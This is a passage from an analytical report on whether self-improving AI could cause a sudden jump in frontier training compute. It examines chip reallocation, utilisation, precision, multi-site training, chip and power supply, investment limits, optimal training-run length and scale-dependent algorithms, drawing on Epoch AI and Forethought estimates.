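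Serving clusters can also be used for reinforcement learning without rearranging their chips. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers, which is the same kind of computation as serving customers. Morrison and colleagues found that generation used 87% of the energy in the last training stages of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. A developer could therefore switch serving chips to reinforcement learning fairly easily, although those stages were only a small part of Olmo 3's total training compute.

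### Keeping the chips busier

Perfect utilisation would only double or triple the compute of a typical large run, and no real run achieves it. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limit a low ceiling because it caps the gain however capable the AI becomes.

AI systems already do this kind of optimisation. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of it. No speedup of this kernel alone could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers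 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, according to Google Cloud.

Larger speed-ups usually come from code that had more room for improvement. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that AI-written kernels for Meta's recommendation models run 1.2 to 17 times as fast as versions in PyTorch, a standard programming library. *AsmEvo* (2026) tested an AI system on 30 benchmark kernels for AMD chips and on kernels from production software. The average speed-up was 1.35x on the benchmark but only 1.09x and 1.18x on two groups of production kernels. If every part of a training run became 1.18 times as fast, utilisation would rise from 40% to about 47%.

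Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the most impressive figures, which come from a test that Anthropic gives each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

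These results show rapid progress in AI's ability to optimise code, but the speed-ups don't carry over to production training. A run that already uses 40% of its chips' peak cannot become 52 times as fast on the same chips without skipping most of its operations. If the whole speed-up in the test came from keeping the chip busier, the starting code must have used less than 2% of the chip's peak. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

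Reinforcement learning might leave more room than pretraining to get more out of existing chips. In the Olmo 3 runs, the chips that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for other chips to generate answers. Morrison and colleagues had already done a lot of engineering to reduce these delays, so the remaining ones are probably hard to remove.

### Using shorter numbers

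Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Switching a run from 16 to 8 bits could therefore double its training compute in the same time, because an operation counts as one FLOP at either precision.

The model may improve less than the FLOP count suggests, because shorter numbers bring larger rounding errors, which can make training unstable. A developer that already trains in 8 bits can't get this gain again. One of the models in Denain and Wu's sample, MiniMax-M2, was trained that way. The leading American companies don't publish which number formats they train in.

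AI can help make low-precision code faster. *AsmEvo*'s best result in one of its production groups was a 1.31x speed-up of an 8-bit kernel. Keeping a frontier training run stable at lower precision is a different problem, and we can infer little about it from kernel optimisation results.

### Training across several sites

A developer's chips are spread over many sites. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, of which Epoch AI places about 470,000 at one Amazon campus in Indiana. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that campus could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly as much as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could. A larger run would have to use several sites, and Anthropic would also have to combine chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which need different software.

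The connections between sites limit how well this works. In the usual method, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and all the sites exchange their proposed adjustments after every step. If the model has a trillion parameters and the adjustment to each parameter takes 16 bits, each site must send 16 trillion bits per step. This takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 trillion bits per second.

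Suppose that 500,000 H100s share the work at 40% utilisation and that each step covers 60 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the calculation takes 1.8 seconds, only slightly longer than the exchange. If the chips had to wait for each exchange, they would be idle almost half the time. Developers can send data while the chips are still calculating, compress the adjustments, or exchange them less often, but the last two can make the model learn less from each step. AlphaEvolve and the kernel-writing systems haven't addressed this problem, since their reported gains come from code on individual chips and from job scheduling.

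### Comparing the largest possible run with the trend

The multiples for OpenAI's R&D fleet compare a hypothetical run with the company's actual ones, but a jump is measured against the trend line. If the trend rises 4.5x a year from GPT-3, it reaches about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of March 2026. OpenAI started 2026 with the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s. The table shows how much computation those chips could have done in 90 days if the connections between sites caused no delays.

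| OpenAI's chips in one 90-day run | Training compute | Multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| R&D half of the fleet, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 |
| Entire fleet | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.8 |
| Entire fleet at 60% utilisation | 8.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.2 |
| Entire fleet at 60% utilisation, 8-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 8.4 |

Even the last run would fall slightly short of a jump, although it would be more than 30 times the size of Grok 4. Extending it to six months would double its compute while the trend rose by about 45%, so the run would reach between 11 and 12 times the trend. Waiting for a larger fleet would not help much, because OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, slightly more slowly than the trend.

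The result depends strongly on the assumed trend. If the trend is 4x a year, the last run in the table would be 17 times the trend level, but at 5x a year it would be only 4.6 times. Under favourable assumptions, reallocation can produce a jump, but only if a developer commits nearly all of its compute to the run.

Several developers together could produce such a jump more easily. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. In a joint 90-day run at ordinary utilisation and 16-bit precision, these chips would perform about ten times as many operations as the trend predicts. The companies would have to merge their efforts, or a government would have to force them to, but neither would require self-improving AI.

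### What such a run would cost the developer

A run on the entire fleet would stop nearly everything else the developer does. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and their payments help to fund its chips. Customers who lost access for three months would go to competitors, and many might not come back. Using only the R&D chips would avoid losing customers, but it would halt the experiments that lead to better algorithms. That would set the developer back more if its AI researchers had just become very productive.

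The large run also needs preliminary experiments if it is to succeed. In the Moshi project, which was far smaller, debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the compute. A developer that skipped testing would risk a quarter or more of its annual compute on a single attempt. It could do the experiments first, but that would take months of preparation, so it could not respond immediately to a breakthrough in AI research.

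Reallocation also works only once. After a developer has moved all its chips into one run, later runs can grow only as fast as its fleet. Efficiency gains run out in the same way. Reallocation therefore can't cause lasting faster growth, but a one-off gain is still a jump if it reaches ten times the trend, and forecasts of the largest run would stay wrong until the trend caught up.

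## Studies of how fast AI could add chips, power and data centres

A developer that has already moved all its chips onto one training run needs new chips to increase its training compute further. Engineers have to design the chips, factories have to make them, and someone has to build a data centre and find the electricity to run them. AI could probably speed up the design work a great deal. The later stages depend on machines, construction and permits, and they take most of the time.

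### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7x to 4.1x), doubling about every seven months. The estimate is based on quarterly chip sales, but the installed stock grows at the same rate as sales if sales grow steadily for long enough.

More recent growth has been slower. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The older estimate includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold as Nvidia's H100 met the demand created by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Nvidia's sales did not yet include its next generation of chips. For the next year or two, 2.5x a year looks like a better guide than the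 older estimate.

Some of these chips are not running yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts chips on delivery, before they are installed. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Companies are already shortening this delay, so AI could save a few months at most.

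Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips. If the largest run always used the same share of the world's chips for the same length of time, it would fall further below the 4–5x trend every year. The leading developers have avoided this partly by taking a larger share. Epoch AI illustrates how long that can last with an example in which two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five.

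### What a sudden rise in chip output would do

If the stock of chips normally grows 3.3x a year, manufacturers add 2.3 chips during the year for every chip in operation at the start. If AI kept chip output at twice its normal level from the first day of the year, they would add 4.6. The stock would end the year at 5.6 times its starting size, only 1.7 times as large as it would have been without the doubling.

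In general, if the stock normally grows by a factor of g in a year and output suddenly becomes m times its normal level, then

stock after one year ÷ stock on trend = (1 + m × (g − 1)) ÷ g

| Chip output compared with normal | Stock after a year, if it normally grows 3.3x | Stock after a year, if it normally grows 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times trend | 1.6 times trend |
| 4 times | 3.1 | 2.8 |
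| 10 times | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| 16 times | 11.5 | 10.0 |

Output would have to rise 14- to 16-fold on the first day for the stock to reach ten times its trend level within a year. Even if output stayed at double its trend for many years, the stock would approach twice its own trend level but never exceed it.

Training compute is growing faster than the stock of chips, and doubling chip output would barely close the gap. With doubled output, the stock would grow 5.6-fold in a year on the older estimate and fourfold on the newer one, while the trend in training compute rises 4.5-fold. A training run that used a constant share of the world's chips would end the year at about 1.2 times the trend level on the older estimate, or slightly below it on the newer one.

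In 2023, the chip industry's best recent year, quarterly additions grew sixfold. If their annual growth rose from 2.5x back to that rate for one year, the total stock would end up about 1.4 times its trend. A single manufacturer can grow faster for a short time. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest. That one quarter's shipments had more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. But a surge like this depends on factory space and components secured long before, so it doesn't show that output can respond to a breakthrough within three months.

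### Lead times from order to operation

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long a company has to wait for more compute, depending on how much it wants to spend. Small amounts are available immediately because someone else has already built the data centre. Larger amounts require new data centres, then new power plants, and finally new chip factories.

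| What the company has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 months |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 12–24 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 24–36 |
| Upgrade an existing chip factory | $30 billion | about 24 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 48–60 |

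On these figures, every tenfold increase in compute adds around a year to the lead time. Epoch AI expects investors to expand about tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next step, so longer lead times slow growth. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2x a year in mid-2025, a rate that would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Epoch AI also considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months.

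Companies can order chips, start construction and apply for a power connection at the same time, so the slowest step determines when the compute becomes available. Even if AI reduced chip design to a single day, companies would still have to wait for a factory that could make the chips.

### What AI could shorten

Chip design has the most to gain from AI, because engineers do nearly all of it on computers. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) gives estimates from people interviewed for an earlier report on chip design. They thought that an AI system with only narrow design skills, but 100 times the speed of a human designer, might improve computing power per dollar by 1.5x to 4x within a year, compared with the usual gain of about 1.3x. A "perfect" chip design might be 10 to 100 times better than today's, or more.

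Even the top of the first range would not be enough for a jump. If every chip sold from the first day of the year had four times the usual computing power, the stock would end the year at about three times its trend level. The perfect design could produce a jump, but a 100x improvement is the most that Forethought thinks is possible within the current approach to building chips. A design that gives more computing power per dollar also may not give more per silicon wafer or per watt, which it would need to do if factory capacity or electricity were the scarce resource.

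A finished chip design doesn't increase anyone's compute until a factory can make it in quantity. Forethought expects it to take many months to fit new technology into factories and build up a stock of new chips. Upgrading a factory to produce more takes longer. The machines come mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which delivers them 12 to 18 months after the order, according to Epoch AI. Installing them and reducing the share of faulty chips brings the total to about two years. AI might help reduce faults, since finding the cause of a defect is largely a matter of analysing data, but the gain is limited because output can't rise further once every chip works.

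Building a new chip factory in the United States took about two and a half years on average between 2010 and 2020. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, expected construction at its Arizona site to take around three years. Permits and preparation add to these times.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Connecting the two requires a specialised manufacturing process called advanced packaging. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* identified memory production and packaging as the steps that limited how many AI chips the industry could make. An AI-designed processor would ease the memory shortage only if it needed less memory than its predecessor, so reducing memory needs may be a more useful goal for AIs that design chips than raw speed.

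Data centre construction times vary widely. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Meta's Hyperion, planned for more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW), will take four to five years. Very large sites usually open in stages, so a developer can start using the first building while the others are still being built. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

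Colossus is the best evidence that lead times can shrink under pressure, but AI contributed little to that. AI systems could write building plans, schedule deliveries and find mistakes early. Without capable robots, they couldn't pour concrete or install transformers, so the supply of workers would become the next limit. Epoch AI considers further gains from robots or AI-optimised projects very speculative and does not expect them to prevent a slowdown.

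### Electricity, and how large a run could be by 2030

A jump in September 2026 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Supplying that much compute in a 90-day run at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision would take the equivalent of 13 million H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centre capacity for 1.7 million H100 equivalents, so at the same efficiency the run would need 14 to 15 GW. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve both the number of chips and the power. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

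Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines how far power, chips, data and communication delays would let training runs grow, and concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. It starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, using 27 MW of power. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips should cut the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit numbers by a factor of 2, and a longer run by a factor of 3, for a combined factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's training run, or 6 GW.

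| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power at many US sites together | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication and processing delays within the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study assumes growth of 4x a year, so the trend predicts roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the start of 2030. A jump would take ten times as much compute, and the three savings can't offset the increase because the trend already includes them. The jump would therefore need around 60 GW of power, which is more than the 2 to 45 GW that Epoch AI thought the best-supplied developer could obtain across the United States. It would also need more than twice the chip production in Epoch AI's central estimate. With growth of 4.5x a year, the trend alone would reach about 6 × 10²⁹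 FLOP by the start of 2030, and a jump would exceed the ranges for both power and chips.

Some of these limits now look too strict. The study projected that all AI data centres in the United States would have 30 GW by 2030, and that the largest developer could use 8 GW of this for one run. OpenAI alone now expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Chip supply is also on track for the 100 million H100 equivalents that the study's central estimate requires for one run. If the total sold grows 2.5x a year, it would rise from 20 million at the end of 2025 to almost 800 million by the end of 2029.

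Even with faster construction, developers are not on course for a jump in training compute. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 6.3-fold in two years. If chips also keep improving at the recent rate, its computing power will have grown roughly 11-fold. The trend in training compute rises twentyfold over the same period. A 90-day training run on all of OpenAI's chips would therefore fall from 2.8 times the trend in early 2026 to about 1.5 times in early 2028.

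A developer can get more electricity if it is willing to pay for new power stations. Epoch AI thinks companies could expand gas or solar power rapidly within three to five years of deciding to do so. It also thinks the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. That would hardly deter a company that could afford the chips, but training compute would grow about 90-fold in three years on its current trend.

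### Whether a software explosion would shorten the delays

Chan and colleagues left hardware out of their analysis because of these delays, but Forethought thinks a software explosion might shorten them. It expects developers to exhaust the fastest improvements first, then turn to chip designs that existing factories can make without new equipment, while also working to shorten the delays.

Chan and colleagues describe hardware cycles as they are now, while Forethought describes them after a huge advance in software, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. How quickly hardware could be added after such an advance depends on how much of the waiting time comes from slow thinking. The Colossus data centre took between a sixth and a third of the usual time to build. If superhuman planning could speed up factory upgrades by the same factor, they would take four to eight months instead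 of 24, and new output could begin within a year of a software breakthrough. However, nobody has shown that work on a chip factory can be sped up like work on a data centre, and the additional output would still have to be more than ten times the normal level.

In the longer run, robots could build factories that make more robots and more chips. Chip output would have to double about every seven weeks for this process to put the stock of chips ten times above its 3.3x trend within one year, or every three months to do so within two years. Output now doubles every seven to nine months, and much of that growth comes from better chips rather than more factories. Forethought also points out that developers may already have raised the share of chips they use for training by then, which would make the remaining growth harder to speed up.

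If the growth in chips came only a few years after a software explosion, forecasters would have seen the factories going up.

### What the money can buy

AI companies and their suppliers already spend so much that they have limited room for a sudden increase. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output and about 3% of US GDP. The biggest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected on its *AI data centers* page that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would need lenders or investors to pay for further growth.

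A jump in the stock of chips requires a 14- to 16-fold increase in chip output, which would cost about $15 trillion a year at current prices, roughly a seventh of the world's economic output. Spending on that scale is consistent with GATE, the model of optimal investment, in which the best choice is to spend $25 trillion on AI immediately. Epoch AI, which developed GATE, calls this result dubious because investors don't know what they would get for the money. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

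Self-improving AI could remove much of investors' doubt about returns. Epoch AI acknowledges that its forecast of a slowdown assumes investors will wait to see returns, and that better ways to predict AI's economic value could shorten the wait. An "AI Manhattan Project" with enormous government funding might also speed up construction. But factories would still take time to build, and a sudden increase in spending would mostly raise the price of existing chips.

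OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing even faster, at 4x a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the growth of these budgets would slow, but it has not. But the price of an hour of GPU time rose by about 30% in 2026, and some of the spending went on chips that other companies had already installed. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, a price that Epoch AI suspects may include a large premium.

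Renting from competitors is the fastest way to turn money into compute, and it requires no new chips. But OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so renting all the rest would have increased its compute only seven- to tenfold.

Growth of 4x a year will become hard to maintain once the leading developers can no longer take chips from others. Epoch AI calculates that total AI capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even if chips kept steadily improving. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues also name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. The first large effect of self-improving AI on physical compute might therefore be to prolong the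 existing trend.

### Permits, utilities and borders

Some delays come from permitting rather than engineering. Environmental reviews under US federal law took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money to build. AI could write the applications in hours, but officials, courts and affected residents would still need time to respond.

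Utilities may also object to how a data centre gets its electricity. Amazon bought a data centre campus next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and wanted to take up to 960 megawatts directly from the plant. Two utilities asked regulators to limit it to the 300 megawatts it was already buying, arguing that the deal would let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs. Epoch AI expects that similar disputes could delay other deals. A more capable AI system wouldn't settle them, because they are about who pays for the grid.

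A government that treated AI as an emergency could override many of these objections on its own territory, but not across the whole supply chain, which runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought suggests that China and the Gulf states might have an advantage if growth depended on building factories quickly, because they have strong industry and fewer regulatory hurdles. But China would start far behind in chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has gone there, compared with 72% to the United States, and that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

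## Whether a self-improving developer would want a larger run

A developer whose AI systems keep finding better algorithms has a reason to put off any large training run. If it waited a few months, it could train a better model on the same chips, using the algorithms available then. Faster software progress should therefore make training runs shorter, and a shorter run on the same chips uses less compute. But if the new algorithms only help in large runs, the developer would want a larger run.

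### The best length for a run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, treat the length of a run as a decision about when to start. A developer wants the best possible model by a deadline T and starts training at time S. An earlier start gives the chips more time, and a later start gives the run better algorithms, which the calculation assumes stay fixed once training begins. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a continuous rate g and the number of chips is constant, the effective compute of the finished model is proportional to

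e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor is the efficiency of the algorithms at the start, and the second is the running time. The derivative with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

T − S = 1/g

Each day of waiting gains more from better algorithms than it loses in training time, but only until that point.

If efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1 and the best run length is about 11 months. If self-improving AI makes software progress ten times as fast, efficiency triples every five weeks and the best length falls to 33 days. On the same chips, the best run would use a tenth as much compute. A developer that kept to an 11-month run would end up with about 1/800 of the effective compute it could have had by the same deadline.

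Real runs would shrink by less, because many are much shorter than 11 months. Chan and colleagues put current runs at three months or more. A 90-day run would be too long only once software progress became about 3.7 times as fast as it is now. At ten times the current pace, the best length would be 33 days, and shortening a 90-day run to that length would reduce its training compute by a factor of 2.7. The penalty for keeping the 90-day run would also be modest, since it would still reach about half the effective compute of a 33-day run.

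A shorter run can be just as large if it uses more chips. Sevilla and colleagues note that developers who rent chips have an incentive to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of them. A developer with its own fleet could also train briefly on more chips by moving them from other work for a month. But OpenAI's entire fleet at the start of 2026 would have performed only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 33 days, roughly the trend level for a single run.

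The formula applies even though developers rarely work towards a fixed deadline. Many companies start runs at different times, and Sevilla and colleagues argue that the most impressive model released in any given quarter will come from the company whose run is closest to the best length. They also expect uncertainty to shorten runs further, because a company that cannot predict the next improvement should avoid committing its chips for long.

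### How long runs have been getting

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI breaks the growth in training compute since 2018 into 1.69x a year from more chips, 1.53x from longer runs and 1.41x from faster chips. Longer runs therefore account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how fast training compute would have grown without longer runs. It compares the actual training compute of the largest language models with what the same hardware could have performed in exactly one year. Actual compute has grown 4.8x a year since 2020, while compute at the fixed duration has grown only 3.2x a year. The 3.2x is uncertain (90% confidence interval 2.3x to 4.3x) because only 19 of the 42 models had usable estimates of training time. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did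 not add chips any faster, the largest run would be a third below the old trend after one year.

Epoch AI expects that to happen around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. It uses the same reasoning as Sevilla and colleagues. If algorithms improve 3x a year and computing power per dollar improves 1.35x a year, the best length for a training run is 8.6 months (6.1 to 14.2). The original 2022 calculation gave 1.2 years because it used a slower rate of algorithmic progress, taken from image recognition.

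Growing budgets would shorten the best length further if a developer had to buy all its chips before starting. Epoch AI leaves budget growth out because it thinks developers can add chips during a run, with some engineering effort. Sevilla and colleagues calculated with their older growth rates that the best length was 6.5 months with a fixed set of chips and 10.2 months if the developer kept adding new ones.

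All these limits assume that software progress continues at its historical pace. If that pace doubled, the 8.6-month limit would fall to 4.8 months. Self-improving AI could therefore remove one of the sources of growth in training compute well before it caused an intelligence explosion.

### Improvements that arrive during or after training

The assumption that a training run locks in its algorithms is only partly true. A developer can pause a run partway through and resume it with faster code or better data. Changing the model's architecture is much harder, because its parameters were learned for the old one.

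The effect on the best length depends on how much of the progress a developer can add late, and on when it does so. Let f be the share of the growth rate g that comes from such improvements. If they arrive during training, they help only with the remaining computation, and the best length becomes

−ln(1 − f) ÷ (f × g)

If they arrive after training and improve the whole model, the best length becomes

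1 ÷ ((1 − f) × g)

The table applies both formulas to software progress at ten times the current pace.

| Share of progress a developer can add late | Best length if added during training | Best length if added after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 days | 33 days |
| Half | 46 days | 66 days |
| Nine-tenths | 85 days | 11 months |

Improvements added after training make much more difference. If a developer could apply nine-tenths of all progress to finished models, the best training run would still last 11 months at ten times the current pace of progress. That is the same as the best length at today's pace when no progress can be added after training.

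Reasoning models show that such improvements can be large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which developers can apply after pretraining. Chan and colleagues list repeated upgrades of this kind as a way to avoid long training runs, but they don't know how far developers can take this approach.

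Developers can also introduce better data partway through a training run. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from data quality rather than new algorithms. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for the whole development process that range from 3.5x to 10x a year. Even without acceleration, the best run length would be about 10 months at the lowest rate and 5 months at the highest.

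Repeated upgrades also complicate the count of training compute. Each upgrade adds to the total FLOP used to train the model, so a model that a developer keeps improving for a year could reach a very large total even though no single stage was unusually large.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The best-length formula assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

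The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. For each version, they measured how much compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than 2x. All the tested changes together, including the switch to Transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, cut it by 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements the researchers could not test, the total stayed below 100x.

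Next, they trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer in the smallest runs and 29 times as much in larger ones. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a ratio of 77. By contrast, replacing several post-2017 components at once made almost no difference to how quickly performance improved with compute.

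A second improvement whose benefit grows with scale is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The usual rule in 2020 favoured large models with relatively little data. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases model size and data equally as compute grows. The two rules give similar results in small runs, but the newer rule's advantage grows with the size of the run.

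Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The Transformer contributed 352x, the Chinchilla rule 3.7x, and the remaining improvements 2.6x. The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20x, less than chips improve in a decade under Moore's law.

These results come from models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 require a very long extrapolation. Better tuning might also help the LSTM, because researchers have put far less work into scaling it. But the main result, that the two scale-dependent changes explain most of the gain, holds when the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller. More seriously, the study covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning.

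Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the study to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that progress would have come from the Transformer. At the slower pace, the best-length formula gives a run of 19 months instead of 10.

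Forethought also argues that the study may understate how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, as a constant 2x gain. One other study found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another found 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works better at scale too, but there is no conclusive evidence.

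### When better algorithms call for more compute

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show why scale dependence matters for self-improving AI. Forecasters usually assume that capability C is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A and T are in units that make them comparable. Better algorithms increase capability only as long as A is smaller than T. Beyond that, further improvements are useless until the developer trains with more compute.

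Suppose that A and T both start at 1, and that a software breakthrough then raises A to 10.

| Situation | Capability in the usual model | Capability in the scale-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 1 | 1 |
| Better algorithms, same compute | 10 | 1 |
| Same algorithms, ten times the compute | 10 | 10 |
| Better algorithms, ten times the compute | 100 | 100 |

In the usual model, a tenfold larger run multiplies capability by 10 both before and after the breakthrough. In the scale-dependent model, the breakthrough adds no capability at first, but a tenfold larger run then multiplies capability by 100 instead of 10, which makes the larger run ten times as rewarding.

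Shortening a run reduces capability more after the breakthrough than before. Capability then depends on the square of training compute, so cutting a run from 90 days to 33 would reduce it about sevenfold. The developer would also gain nothing by waiting for better algorithms, because it lacks the training compute to make full use of the ones it has. It would want to enlarge the run until it could use them fully.

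No one knows how close real algorithms are to this extreme. Cunningham and colleagues say Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that the usual model is wrong. That claim seems too strong for experiments on such small networks, although the gap between LSTMs and Transformers clearly grew over the range they tested.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were increasing compute and had no use for any other kind. If so, AI researchers working with a fixed set of chips might look for algorithms suited to that scale and find many of them. Past progress would then be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion on existing hardware, and the developer would have less need for a large run.

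Scale dependence also affects how developers discover algorithms. An algorithm that looks mediocre in a small experiment may be excellent in a large one. Forethought argues that greater compute makes such algorithms easier to recognise, because their advantage over a well-tuned older method becomes obvious. A developer whose AI systems propose thousands of ideas might therefore want some very large test runs, but it could run only a few.

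### Experiments and AI researchers as rival uses

A larger training run takes chips away from experiments. How much this hurts research depends on whether good researchers can make up for having fewer chips, perhaps by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones to run.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage increase in a company's compute per employee when employees become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A value above 1 means labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily, and a value below 1 means each is of limited use without the other.

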